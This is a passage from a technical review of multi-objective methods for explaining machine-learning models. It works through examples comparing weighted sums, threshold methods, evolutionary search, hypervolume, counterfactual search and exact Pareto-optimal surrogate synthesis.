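| 1 | 2 and 6 | 0 | 16 |

Every row is Pareto-optimal, but the weight should not be zero. At $\lambda = 0$ only robustness counts, so attributions of 100 and 100 are as good as 4 and 4, although they are far less faithful. In general, the minimiser of a weighted sum is certain to be Pareto-optimal if all the weights are positive, as De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) state in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a paper on structural design.

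The same principle applies with more inputs and features. Gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness are all sums of squares, so their weighted total is a quadratic function of the attributions. Minimising it, with or without linear constraints, is a quadratic programme, and standard solvers can find the global minimum. Maximum robustness and the L1 norm need an extra step because they involve maxima and absolute values. For maximum robustness, POE adds a variable $\Delta_n$ for each input, requires it to be at least as large as every squared difference between that input's attributions and the others, and minimises the sum of the $\Delta_n$. It handles the L1 norm similarly, with an upper bound on each absolute value.

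If all pairs of inputs count as equally similar, and we use only gradient matching and average robustness, we can write down the solution directly. Each optimal attribution vector is a weighted average of the gradient at that input and the mean gradient over all inputs. In the $x^2$ example, the mean gradient is 4, and giving the two measures equal weight moves each attribution two thirds of the way from its gradient to that mean.

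### New inputs and Gaussian processes

The quadratic programme gives explanations only for inputs known in advance. If another input arrives, adding it and solving again can change the explanations that users have already received. Tadesse and colleagues therefore also look for an explanation function $E(x)$, which gives an attribution vector for any input.

The explanation $E$ can be found with Gaussian process regression, which estimates an unknown function from noisy observations. The method starts from a prior distribution over functions, in which a kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The model's gradients at a sample of inputs serve as noisy observations of $E$. The most probable function has to stay close to these gradients, which corresponds to faithfulness, and fit the correlations set by the kernel, which corresponds to robustness and smoothness.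 A larger weight on robustness tightens the prior, so the estimate follows individual gradients less closely.

Tadesse and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the optimum of the weighted objective as the number of sampled inputs grows, if the inputs are spread uniformly and the prior carries no information about the overall level of the attributions. The result covers gradient matching, average robustness and smoothness, but not the L1 norm, maximum robustness or function matching.

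It also requires an unusual definition of similarity, namely minus the inverse of the kernel, which can be negative. Take three equally spaced inputs and a Gaussian kernel whose length scale equals the spacing. Neighbouring inputs then have a similarity of about 1.52, but the two outer inputs have one of −0.67. The term for that outer pair therefore rewards explanations for being different, which isn't what most people mean by robustness. (The loss as a whole still favours explanations that vary slowly.)

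### Averaging existing explanations

POE computes attributions from scratch. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead combine attributions from existing methods. Their method, AGG, takes a weighted average

$$\phi^{\omega} = \sum_i \omega_i \phi^i, \qquad \omega_i \geq 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1,$$

where $\phi^i$ is the attribution vector from method $i$. There are two sets of weights here: the $\omega_i$ say how much each method contributes, and weights like POE's say how much each measure matters. For measures based on squared errors, finding the best $\omega_i$ is again a quadratic programme, but it has only one unknown per method rather than one per feature.

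Averaging helps when the methods err in different directions. If the gradient is 4 and two methods give 2 and 6, each has a squared error of 4, but their average has no error. Decker and colleagues prove that, in general, the loss of the average equals the weighted average of the separate losses minus a term that grows with the disagreement between the methods. But if the methods give 6 and 8, no average of the two is closer to 4 than 6 is.

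A combination of two explanations can have lower average sensitivity than either one alone. If one explanation rises by 1 between two inputs and the other falls by 1, their average doesn't change. Bhatt and colleagues argued that the best combination puts all the weight on one explanation, but they minimised an upper bound on the sensitivity rather than the sensitivity itself.

Decker and colleagues tested AGG on ImageNet photographs, fitting the weights on 50 altered inputs and evaluating them on 200 new ones. Some of their results for the image classifier ResNet18 over 500 images show how much the two goals conflicted. Relative input stability measures the change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Lower is better in both columns.

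| What AGG optimised | Infidelity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 2.82 | 5.73 |
| Robustness only | 2.97 | 3.27 |
| Both | 2.83 | 3.62 |

Optimising faithfulness and robustness together barely reduced faithfulness and kept most of the gain in robustness. The best scores of any single method were 3.14 for infidelity and 3.61 for stability, each from a different method.

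The best weights varied widely from image to image. In a separate test, Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME with different L1 penalties, and AGG gave strongly penalised versions more weight when the object in the photograph was small. This suggests that no single penalty suits every image. However, AGG has to run all the base methods for each prediction, and it can't correct a weakness they all share.

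### How well POE performs

Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME and AGG on eight simple functions of three features, including cubic, exponential and sine functions. They varied POE's and AGG's weights, and for SmoothGrad and LIME they varied the size of the neighbourhood that each method samples. On most of the functions, only POE covered the whole front, and AGG could do no better than its base explanations allowed. (They also included an evolutionary search, which they criticise for giving the user no control over which trade-offs it returns.)

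POE was bound to do well in this comparison because it minimises the same losses that the comparison uses as scores. The result shows that the other methods could be improved on these losses, but not that people would find POE's explanations more useful. AGG did poorly partly because its base explanations were three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME. For gradient matching and average robustness, with all inputs equally similar, every optimal explanation is an average of the gradient and the mean gradient. If AGG had received those two as base explanations, it would also have covered the whole front.

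The largest experiment used ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. Tadesse and colleagues took 1,000 query images and up to 1,000 separate images to estimate the explanation function. As they added images, the total loss approached that of the quadratic programme exponentially fast. This is good evidence that the Gaussian process is an accurate shortcut, but the experiment did not compare POE with other methods. The comparison with other methods on a network of this kind used only ten images. POE's explanations were again Pareto-optimal, while those of the other methods clustered in a small part of the front.

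On inputs with few features, POE took about 0.00 seconds per choice of weights, compared with 0.13 for LIME, 0.39 for SmoothGrad and 33 for AGG. But Tadesse and colleagues list scalability as a limitation, because POE slows down when solving a large quadratic programme. For 1,000 images of 244 by 244 pixels, the size they report, POE must find about 60 million attributions.

Their experiments did not include a user test. They cite user studies, including *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024), to argue that different tasks need different properties. That study also made its explanations by adding up losses, but the goal was only to make them clearly different from one another, not optimal. It can therefore support the claim that properties matter to users, but not the claim that a Pareto-optimal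 explanation helps more than a nearly optimal one.

### What a weight means

Mathematically, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between units of the two measures. With weights of 0.5 each, POE accepts one more unit of faithfulness loss if it saves more than one unit of robustness loss. Weights are easily read as the importance of each measure, though. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that tunes existing explanation methods, calls the user's weights degrees of importance.

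Changing the units therefore changes what a weight means. Take the invented explanations A, B and C, with these scores (higher is better):

| Explanation | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A has a better total than C when the weight on faithfulness is above 0.5. If we express conciseness as a percentage, so that A scores 10 and C scores 90, the weight has to be above 0.99. The Pareto set is the same either way.

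Summing losses over inputs can make their relative scale depend on the number of inputs, which is easy to overlook. With $N$ inputs, there are $N$ faithfulness terms but $N(N-1)/2$ robustness pairs. If all pairs count equally, equal weights on the two losses leave each attribution $1/(N+1)$ as far from the mean gradient as its own gradient is. That fraction is a third for two inputs but less than 1% for 100, where all inputs get almost the same explanation. Dividing each loss by its number of terms largely solves this problem.

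The effect of a given set of weights also depends on the model. In the experiments by Decker and colleagues, the infidelity of the single methods differed by up to 0.67 on ResNet18 but only 0.06 on MobileNetV2, another image classifier. AGG added infidelity and average sensitivity with equal weights on both models, so faithfulness should have had less influence on MobileNetV2. Consistent with this, optimising both measures closed 63% of the infidelity gap between the robustness-only and faithfulness-only versions on ResNet18, and 40% on MobileNetV2.

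A curved scale affects the trade-off more strongly than a linear one. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (Zhang, Hóu and colleagues, 2021) extracts rules from random forests, which combine many decision trees. It scores a rule set by a weighted sum of its fidelity and an S-shaped function of its size. With ten features and two classes, a rule set with 20 conditions has a size score of 0.5, and one with 40 has a size score of 0.007. Cutting a rule set from 40 conditions to 20 therefore raises the size score by almost 0.5, while cutting it from 400 to 40 raises it by less than 0.01.

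### Explanations that no weight can reach

Even with sensible units, a weighted sum can miss good explanations. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal. With a weight of $w$ on faithfulness and $1-w$ on conciseness, their totals are

$$A: 0.1 + 0.8w \qquad B: 0.4 + 0.1w \qquad C: 0.9 - 0.8w.$$

A beats B when $w$ is above 3/7 (about 0.43), and C beats B when $w$ is below 5/9 (about 0.56). Every $w$ falls in at least one of these ranges, so B never has the highest total. A user who raises $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches from C, which has 10 of the graph's 100 edges, to A, which has 90, and never sees B, which has 60.

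The reason is that the average of A's and C's scores is (0.5, 0.5), which is better than B's (0.5, 0.4). The weighted total for this average is halfway between the totals for A and C, so at least one of them must beat B. But no explanation scores (0.5, 0.5), and B is the best one available to someone who can inspect at most 60 edges. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on interactive optimisation, gives the standard term for a point like B, which is "unsupported".

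POE's losses don't leave such gaps, because they are convex and any average of two attributions is another possible attribution. A loss is convex if the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. For $x^2$, the attributions (2, 6) have losses of 0 and 16, and (4, 4) has losses of 8 and 0. These losses average 4 and 8, but the average attribution, (3, 5), has lower losses of 2 and 4. De Weer and colleagues give the general condition that if the possible solutions form a convex set and all the losses are convex, every Pareto-optimal solution can be reached with some choice of weights.

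Subgraphs and decision trees don't meet this condition. An edge is either in a subgraph or not, so there is no subgraph halfway between A and C, and the average of two three-question trees is usually not a three-question tree. Attributions can also fail the condition if the measure isn't convex. Entropy isn't convex, as the average of (−1, 0) and (0, 1) showed, and neither is a count of non-zero features. The L1 norm is convex, so POE's use of it helps meet the condition as well as making the optimisation easier.

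A weighted sum is especially likely to miss Pareto-optimal explanations when parts of the input work together. Suppose that a model needs two patterns, and that a subgraph scores 0 for faithfulness with neither pattern, 0.1 with one and 1 with both. A weighted sum that subtracts the same penalty for each pattern will select both or neither, whatever the size of the penalty.

Whether any choice of weights selects an explanation also depends on how the measures are scaled. If we replace conciseness with its logarithm, the explanations keep their order on that measure, and the Pareto set stays the same. But a weight of 0.7 on faithfulness now gives totals of about −0.06 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.04 for C, so B is selected.

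### The threshold method

The threshold method selects B without any such adjustment. It optimises one measure and requires a minimum level on each of the others. If we maximise faithfulness and require a conciseness of at least 0.4, we rule out A and choose B over C, because B has a faithfulness of 0.5 and C has 0.1.

This is called the ε-constraint method in the optimisation literature. According to De Weer and colleagues, its main advantage is that it can reach every Pareto-optimal solution, including those on non-convex parts of the front, because a solution's own scores can always serve as the thresholds. Repeating the search with stricter thresholds finds the whole front. With no threshold, the most faithful explanation is A. Requiring a conciseness above 0.1 gives B, above 0.4 gives C, and no explanation scores above 0.9. *A Multi-objective Perspective on the Cable-Trench Problem*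 (2023) uses this procedure to choose trees within a graph, a problem in which weighted sums also miss solutions.

The method has two drawbacks. If the threshold is too strict, as at the end of that search, no explanation meets it. The search can also return a dominated explanation when scores tie. If another subgraph scored 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.2 for conciseness, a search that required a conciseness of at least 0.2 might return it instead of B. Breaking ties by conciseness prevents this.

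A threshold is often easier to choose than a weight because it is in the units of a single measure. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) switched to thresholds for this reason in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They explain an image classifier with a mask that keeps part of the image and blurs the rest. An earlier method used a weighted sum of the model's response, the mask's area and its smoothness. They object that these quantities are "not commensurate", so the meaning of the trade-off is unclear. They instead fix the area at, say, 10% of the image, allow only smooth masks, and look for the mask with the strongest response. Repeating this for areas from 5% to 80% shows how much of the image the model needs to reach a given response.

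Their algorithm still contains a weighted penalty for masks of the wrong area, but the weight is so large that it works as a constraint and its exact value hardly matters. Fong and colleagues also claim that no mask smaller than the one they select would produce as strong a response. That would follow if they had tried every area and each search had found the best mask, but they tried six areas, and the optimiser may stop at a worse mask because maximising a neural network's response is not a convex problem. Optimising a weighted sum would have the same problem, so switching to thresholds removes the gaps that weights leave but doesn't make the search easier.

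## Searching for a whole set of trade-offs

The threshold method can reach every Pareto-optimal explanation, but each search returns only one, so a user has to repeat it many times to see the whole front. Evolutionary algorithms improve many candidates at once, but they don't guarantee that the results are Pareto-optimal. Exact methods use each explanation they find to rule out some of the remaining possibilities, and on small problems they can prove that they have found the whole front.

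### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate explanations and repeatedly replaces weak candidates with altered copies of strong ones. A popular version for several measures is NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II). Applied to explanatory subgraphs, it takes these steps:

1. Start with a population of, say, 100 subgraphs and score each one on every measure.
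2. Sort the population into layers. The first layer contains the subgraphs that no other member dominates. Set these aside, and the second layer contains the ones that no remaining member dominates, and so on.
3. Within each layer, measure how crowded the scores around each subgraph are.
4. Choose parents, preferring earlier layers and, within a layer, less crowded members. Make 100 new subgraphs by combining edges from two parents and then adding or removing a few edges at random.
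5. Pool the old and new subgraphs, keep the best 100 by layer and then by crowding, and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the first layer is the result.

In an invented example, explanations A, B, C and D have faithfulness and conciseness scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.3). A, B and C form the first layer and D the second. If the search also produces E, with scores of (0.52, 0.38), the first layer has four explanations. If the population has room for only three, NSGA-II uses crowding to choose which to keep. It always keeps the ends of the layer, here A and C. For each of the others, it takes the gap between the two neighbours on each measure, divides it by the range of that measure, and adds the results. B's neighbours are C and E, which gives 0.42/0.8 + 0.52/0.8, or about 1.18. E's neighbours are B and A, which gives 0.4/0.8 + 0.3/0.8, or about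 0.88. E has less empty space around it, so NSGA-II drops it and keeps A, B and C, which are spread over the front.

The search keeps B, although no weighted sum would select it, because it sorts explanations by dominance rather than by total score. It also doesn't need the measures to have slopes, so it can work directly with a count of edges or features. But it requires many evaluations: a population of 100 over 200 rounds means scoring about 20,000 explanations, and if each robustness score needs 20 altered inputs, that adds 400,000 explanations or runs of the model.

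The first layer also contains only the best explanations the search generated, and the output doesn't show whether the search missed a better one.

### Evolved attributions

MOFAE, the method by Wang and colleagues, applies evolutionary search to feature attributions, with faithfulness, robustness and low complexity as its objectives. In the test on eight datasets, it beat six existing methods on all three objectives and returned a more diverse range of trade-offs. A short summary of this work, *Feature Attribution Explanation Based on Multi-Objective Evolutionary Learning* (Wang, Huang and Yao, 2024), presents this diversity as a way to offer different explanations to different stakeholders.

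MOFAE had an advantage in this test because it optimised the measures that the test used, while the existing methods consider at most faithfulness. A method that returns many explanations also has more chances to beat a competitor that returns one, unless the comparison fixes in advance which of them counts. The result also doesn't show that MOFAE finds the whole Pareto front, since an explanation can beat six methods without being Pareto-optimal.

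Tadesse and colleagues tested how much of the front MOFAE finds, using simple functions whose optimal trade-offs they could compute. On a cubic function and an exponential one, MOFAE found few explanations along part of the front and missed the most robust ones. On a cubic function with interactions between features, some of its explanations were dominated. Coverage got worse when they added complexity as a third measure. For one function, MOFAE covered the trade-off between faithfulness and robustness well but missed many of the low-complexity explanations.

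These findings come from the developers of POE, a competing method, and the test suited POE. All the losses were convex, so a weighted sum could reach the whole front, and MOFAE gained nothing from its ability to find unsupported explanations. The search space was also very large. They describe the inputs as a grid with 100 values for each of three features, which makes a million inputs and three million attributions per explanation. MOFAE had to search this space from 106 starting explanations, at least 100 of them from SmoothGrad. Still, one would expect failures of this kind from a search that samples candidates at random. The effect of a third measure is also unsurprising. If the measures are unrelated, the chance that one of two random candidates dominates the other is a half with two measures but only a quarter with three, so sorting by dominance gives the search less guidance.

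An evolutionary search can also lose its trade-offs at the last step. *Model-agnostic local explanation* (Nematzadeh, García-Nieto and colleagues, 2025) uses NSGA-II to explain classifications of diseased citrus leaves by selecting superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with a similar colour or texture. "Densify" and "sparsify" mutation operators adjust the granularity of the selected superpixels during the run, whereas in LIME the user has to fix it beforehand. The method then merges the Pareto-optimal explanations by majority vote. The user gets a single explanation, but it may have none of the qualities that made the original ones Pareto-optimal. For example, if three explanations each consist of one region, and the regions differ, the majority vote selects nothing.

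### Hypervolume

To compare two search methods, we need to score the whole set of explanations each one finds. The usual score is hypervolume, the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two measures, it is the total area covered by the rectangles between each explanation's scores and the reference point, counting overlaps once.

With (0, 0) as the reference point, A's rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, B's has 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and C's has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. To get the area of all three together, we can cut the region into strips by conciseness:

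| Conciseness | Highest faithfulness available | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 (from A) | 0.09 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 (from B) | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.1 (from C) | 0.05 |

The front covers 0.29 with B but only 0.17 without it, so a search that misses B loses about 40% of the hypervolume. Adding D to A, B and C does not change the hypervolume, because D's rectangle lies inside B's. In general, an explanation raises the hypervolume only if no other explanation in the set is at least as good on every measure.

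Changing the units of a measure multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so it doesn't change which set has the largest one, whereas it can change which option has the highest weighted sum. The reference point matters more. If we use the worst score on each measure among A, B, C and D, which is (0.1, 0.1), A and C contribute nothing because each lies on the edge of the region. B then accounts for the entire hypervolume of 0.12. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same reference point. Two sets with the same hypervolume can also offer very different choices.

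### Multi-objective counterfactuals

*Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) applies evolutionary search to counterfactuals, using a modified NSGA-II with four objectives: a prediction close to the desired one, a small change to the input, few changed features, and a result that resembles real data. Earlier methods mostly added such terms into one loss. This search returns a set of counterfactuals, so an applicant can compare, for example, one that changes a single feature a lot with another that changes three features slightly.

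If each feature has a limited list of possible new values, an exact search may be feasible. MAPOCAM, which Raimundo and colleagues published in 2022, does this with branch and bound, a method that builds up solutions one decision at a time and abandons any partial solution that cannot lead to a useful result. With ten possible values for each of ten features there are ten billion combinations, so MAPOCAM has to discard most of them without looking at them. It changes one feature at a time and stops following a branch if

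- an existing counterfactual already costs no more on any measure, since further changes never reduce a cost;
- the branch has changed more features than the user allows; or
- no further change could raise the model's prediction to the required threshold.

The last test requires an upper bound on what the model could predict. MAPOCAM can compute this bound for models in which each feature always pushes the prediction in the same direction, and for ensembles of decision trees. It has no such bound for neural networks, so it must examine many more combinations.

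The other problem is plausibility. A grid of feature values includes combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a very young applicant with large investments. *P2CE* (De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) addresses both problems. It uses an isolation forest, which identifies outliers as points that take few random splits to separate from the rest of the data. P2CE rejects counterfactuals that are outliers and continues the search, since a larger change can lead back to plausible values. This is better than filtering MAPOCAM's results afterwards, because MAPOCAM may already have discarded a plausible counterfactual in favor of an implausible one that required a slightly smaller change.

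P2CE computes the upper bound from SHAP values. It starts from the current prediction and replaces the SHAP value of each feature that can still change with the highest SHAP value for that feature in a large dataset. If the total is below the threshold, P2CE abandons the branch.

However, P2CE leaves out a term of the full bound, for how much the attributions of the fixed features change when the others do, on the grounds that it is usually small. Suppose that a model outputs 1 if an applicant's income and savings are both high, and 0 otherwise, and that half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have high savings. An applicant with high savings but a low income gets a prediction of 0, with SHAP values of −0.375 for income and +0.125 for savings. The highest possible attribution for income is +0.375, so the estimated maximum is 0 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75. A high income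 would actually raise the prediction to 1, so with a threshold of 0.8, P2CE would discard a valid counterfactual. De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the SHAP values can misdirect the search, so their claim that P2CE finds Pareto-optimal solutions for any model is too strong.

They compared MAPOCAM and P2CE on three datasets about credit and income. The objectives were the average change in the numerical features, the largest such change and the number of changed features. Each row of the table covers 50 people, and each cell gives MAPOCAM's result first and P2CE's second.

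| Dataset and model | Hypervolume | Outliers (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, tree ensemble | 0.53 / 0.52 | 4 / 4 | 2.2 / 0.9 |
| Taiwan, tree ensemble | 0.65 / 0.64 | 13 / 6 | 8.0 / 0.5 |
| Adult, tree ensemble | 0.58 / 0.48 | 14 / 1 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.45 / 0.44 | 14 / 5 | 49.6 / 9.3 |
| Taiwan, neural network | 0.41 / 0.39 | 11 / 1 | 118.5 / 0.8 |
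| Adult, neural network | 0.42 / 0.40 | 58 / 11 | 6.2 / 2.3 |

In five of the six cases, P2CE's hypervolume is at most 0.02 lower than MAPOCAM's, and P2CE produces no more outliers, usually far fewer, and is between 2 and 150 times as fast. The exception is the Adult dataset with a tree ensemble, where its hypervolume is 0.10 lower and it is no faster. The comparison somewhat favours MAPOCAM, because MAPOCAM's hypervolume includes outliers that P2CE rejects by design. A better comparison would remove the outliers from both sets first. However, the researchers judged plausibility with an extended isolation forest, which is closely related to the detector that P2CE uses, so P2CE's outlier rates probably look better than they should. DiCE, which returned four counterfactuals per person, was usually the fastest, but its hypervolumes were only 0.24 to 0.41, and between 20% and 93% of its results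 were outliers.

An example from the Adult dataset shows problems that may not show up in these numbers. The model predicted a low income for someone who was unmarried, had no degree and worked 30 hours a week. P2CE returned three counterfactuals: marrying and working 52 hours; marrying and getting a degree; or marrying, working 36 hours and making a capital gain of 7,520. All three plausibly describe people in the data, but marriage is strange advice for someone who wants a higher income. Also, if only capital gains, capital losses and hours count as numerical features, the option with the degree dominates the other two, because it changes no numerical features and only two features overall. The three are Pareto-optimal together only if the distances also count yes-or-no features such as marriage.

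### Why the front is hard to certify

To show that an explanation is Pareto-optimal, we have to rule out every alternative that might dominate it, whereas finding one that does is enough to show that it isn't. *Knowledge Refinement via Rule Selection* (Kolaitis, Popa and Qian, 2019) studies how hard this is for rule sets. The task is to choose a subset of candidate rules that makes few errors on some data and has a small total size. The paper's rules process databases, for example by matching records of the same author, but choosing rules that imitate a model's outputs has the same form.

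The proof uses set cover, the hard problem of covering every element of a set with as few of the available subsets as possible. Suppose there are four elements and three rules, which cover {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. Kolaitis and colleagues construct the data so that each selected rule causes one error, and each uncovered element causes more errors than selecting all the rules would. In this example, each uncovered element causes four errors. The best possible results are then as follows.

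| Number of rules | Fewest errors | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | yes |
| 1 | 9 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | no |

The first two rules cover everything, so they cause only two errors. In general, a result of $k$ errors with $k$ rules is on the front exactly when the smallest cover has $k$ rules. A fast way to decide whether a pair of scores is on the front would therefore also be a fast way to find the size of the smallest cover, and no known algorithm finds that size efficiently for all inputs.

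A pair of scores is on the front if some rule set achieves them and no rule set does better. A rule set that achieves the scores is a short proof of the first condition, but the second has no known short proof in general. Problems that combine two conditions of these types belong to a class called DP, and Kolaitis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pair of scores is on the front is among the hardest problems in that class (DP-complete). Checking whether a given rule set is Pareto-optimal involves only the second condition and is among the hardest problems of that type (coNP-complete).

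These are worst-case results for problems of unlimited size, but explanations are supposed to be small. With 100 candidate rules and at most three in the explanation, there are only about 167,000 possible rule sets, and a computer can score them all. With exactly ten rules in the explanation, there are about 17 trillion. The difficulty therefore depends on how large an explanation the user will consider, and even for large explanations a good solver can often solve a particular case quickly.

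### Exact search for surrogates

Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, use such a solver to find surrogates in the form of decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can join up again. The method needs only the black-box model's outputs for a sample of inputs. Correctness is the share of the sample on which the diagram and the model agree. Explainability is a score that is higher for smaller diagrams and for those that use questions the user prefers.

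One of their examples is a module that decides when an aircraft can trust its camera to keep it near the centre of a runway. Three of the Pareto-optimal diagrams have these scores:

| Diagram | Correctness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Most accurate | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The middle diagram gives up 0.04 of correctness compared with the most accurate one, and gains 0.18 of explainability. A person can state it in one sentence: trust the camera in the morning if the plane starts within 2.5 metres of the centreline, and at any time if it starts within 0.5 metres. (If these three were the only candidates, a weighted sum could find each of them, so they show the value of seeing several trade-offs rather than the need for a new kind of search.)

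To find a diagram, Torfah and colleagues translate the problem into weighted MaxSAT. A MaxSAT problem consists of variables that are true or false and of clauses, which are conditions on them. The solver must satisfy all the hard clauses, and it maximises the total weight of the soft clauses that it satisfies. The translation works as follows:

- Some variables describe the diagram, for example "node 2 asks about the time of day" or "the morning branch of node 2 leads to node 3". Hard clauses ensure that each node asks exactly one question and that links lead only to later nodes or to a final answer, so the diagram has no loops.
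- Each sampled input has a variable that is true if the diagram gives the same output as the model. Making it true is a soft clause with a weight of 1, so the total weight of these clauses is the number of correct outputs.
- Each node has a soft clause that is satisfied if the diagram doesn't use the node. Further soft clauses reward the questions that the user prefers.

The solver maximises the sum of all these weights, which is a weighted sum of correctness and explainability, so each call returns a Pareto-optimal result. The algorithm repeats the call with limits on explainability to find diagrams that maximising a weighted sum alone would miss.

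Each Pareto-optimal result divides the possible scores into four regions. The algorithm can skip two of them, because no result can be better on both measures and any result worse on both is of no interest. It searches the other two, where either correctness is higher and explainability lower or the reverse, in the same way. Each new result divides its region further, and the search continues until no region is left.

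We can apply this to A, B, C and D, using faithfulness as the measure of correctness and conciseness as the measure of explainability. With equal weights, A and C tie at 1.0. Suppose the solver returns C.

| Limits on conciseness | Solver's result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| none | C | keep C |
| above 0.9 | nothing | close the region |
| below 0.9 | A | keep A |
| below 0.1 | nothing | close the region |
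| between 0.1 and 0.9 | B | keep B |
| between 0.4 and 0.9 | nothing | close the region |
| between 0.1 and 0.4 | D | discard D, because B is more faithful and more concise |
| between 0.1 and 0.3 | nothing | close the region |

With eight calls, the algorithm finds the whole Pareto set, including B, and proves that the set is complete. Torfah and colleagues prove that the algorithm always returns only Pareto-optimal diagrams and finds one for every point on the front. If several diagrams have the same two scores, it returns one of them. The user can also steer the search by asking for a more accurate or a more explainable diagram after each result, and can stop when satisfied.

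This proof covers only the sampled inputs. Torfah and colleagues therefore use learning theory to calculate how many random samples they need to ensure, with a chosen confidence, that the diagram that does best on the sample is almost as accurate overall as the best diagram available. For a neural network that decides on bank loans, they needed 365 samples for a confidence of 95% and an error margin of 0.05.

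That number holds only if some diagram in the search space reproduces the model exactly. A diagram with at most seven nodes probably cannot reproduce a network with five hidden layers of 200 units. Without this assumption, their formula gives about 15,000 samples, and the MaxSAT problem grows in proportion. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to other diagrams in the search space, so the best one may still imitate the model poorly.

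The experiments also suggest that the front depends on the sample. For the loan model, the algorithm found seven Pareto-optimal trade-offs with an error margin of 0.05, but four with a margin of 0.03 and 608 samples. Some of the original seven probably appeared Pareto-optimal only because the sample was smaller.

The search also took longer with the larger sample. The median time to find a diagram for the loan model rose from 9 to 18 seconds, and the longest time rose from about 6 to 22 minutes. Proving that a region was empty always took less than a second. These problems were small, with only three to six questions to choose from.

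### Locally Pareto-optimal surrogates

In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) give up part of the guarantee so that they can handle larger problems. They call a surrogate locally Pareto-optimal if no other surrogate dominates it by only a small margin. The user sets the largest margin that counts as small on each measure, called the slack.

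For example, B is 0.1 better than D on both measures. With slacks of 0.05, D is locally Pareto-optimal because B is too far away to count, but with slacks of 0.1, D is not. With large enough slacks, local Pareto-optimality becomes ordinary Pareto-optimality. The method also removes any result that another result dominates, so it would never return both B and D.

The method, ALPO, searches for decision trees in two phases. The first is Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from game-playing programs. It starts with an empty tree and fills one open position at a time with either a question or a final answer. It favors choices that led to good trees earlier but also tries ones it has rarely tried. It then completes the rest of the tree at random, scores the result, and updates its estimates for the choices behind it. Because each tree has two scores, it compares choices using hypervolume.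 This phase can stop at any time and return the best trees so far, but without a guarantee.

In the second phase, a SAT solver checks each of these trees. SAT is the simpler problem of satisfying all the clauses, without weights. The solver looks for a tree that dominates the current one and lies within the slacks. If it finds one, that tree replaces the current one and the check starts again. If no such tree exists, the current tree is locally Pareto-optimal. If time runs out first, ALPO returns the current tree as unverified.

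Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO with a version of the 2021 method restricted to decision trees, and gave each method 20 minutes. They tested 18 problems and discussed four in detail.

| Problem | Features | Global method | ALPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTaxi | 3 | whole front | close to the front |
| Balance Scale | 4 | whole front | close to the front |
| Car Evaluation | 6 | no trees | at least four trees, two of them verified |
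| Yeast | 8 | no trees | at least four trees, two of them verified |

The fronts for the first two problems have 12 points in total, and the tree search alone found eight of them. The solver then raised the correctness of an AutoTaxi tree from 0.916 to 0.918 at the same explainability, which put the tree on the front. That gain is about one more correct output in roughly 435 samples, so the tree search had already come very close.

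On the two larger problems, ALPO has a clear practical benefit because it gives the user some trees instead of none. But nobody knows how close those trees are to the Pareto front, since the only method that could measure this did not finish. The evidence that local results are nearly as good as global ones comes from the easy problems and may not apply to the larger ones.

For explainability, the local guarantee is stronger than it sounds. Trees could have at most five questions, and in three of the four problems all features had the same weight. In those three problems, the explainability score is 20 minus the number of questions, so trees with at least one question score from 15 to 19. The slack for explainability was 5, which covers that whole range, and the slack for correctness was ten samples. A verified tree in those problems can therefore be dominated only by a tree that gets more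 than ten additional samples right.

In AutoTaxi, where the weights differ, a larger tree can have a higher explainability score than a smaller one, although Joshi and colleagues intended the score to put size first. Each unused question adds 5 to the score, while questions about the time of day, the starting position and the clouds add 4, 3 and 1. A tree that asks about the time and then, on two branches, about the position scores 2 × 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 20. A smaller tree that asks about the clouds and then about the position scores 3 × 5 + 1 + 3 = 19.

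Sampling weakens the guarantee more than the slacks do. Joshi and colleagues dropped the assumption that some tree reproduces the model exactly, but to keep the sample small they accepted an error margin of 0.25 with 90% confidence. A measured correctness of 0.918 therefore guarantees a true value of only about 0.67. The actual error is probably much smaller, but the margin is more than ten times the slack for correctness. A tree the solver verified on the sample may therefore still be dominated on the model's full range of inputs.

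## Two objectives: factual and counterfactual explanations of graph predictions

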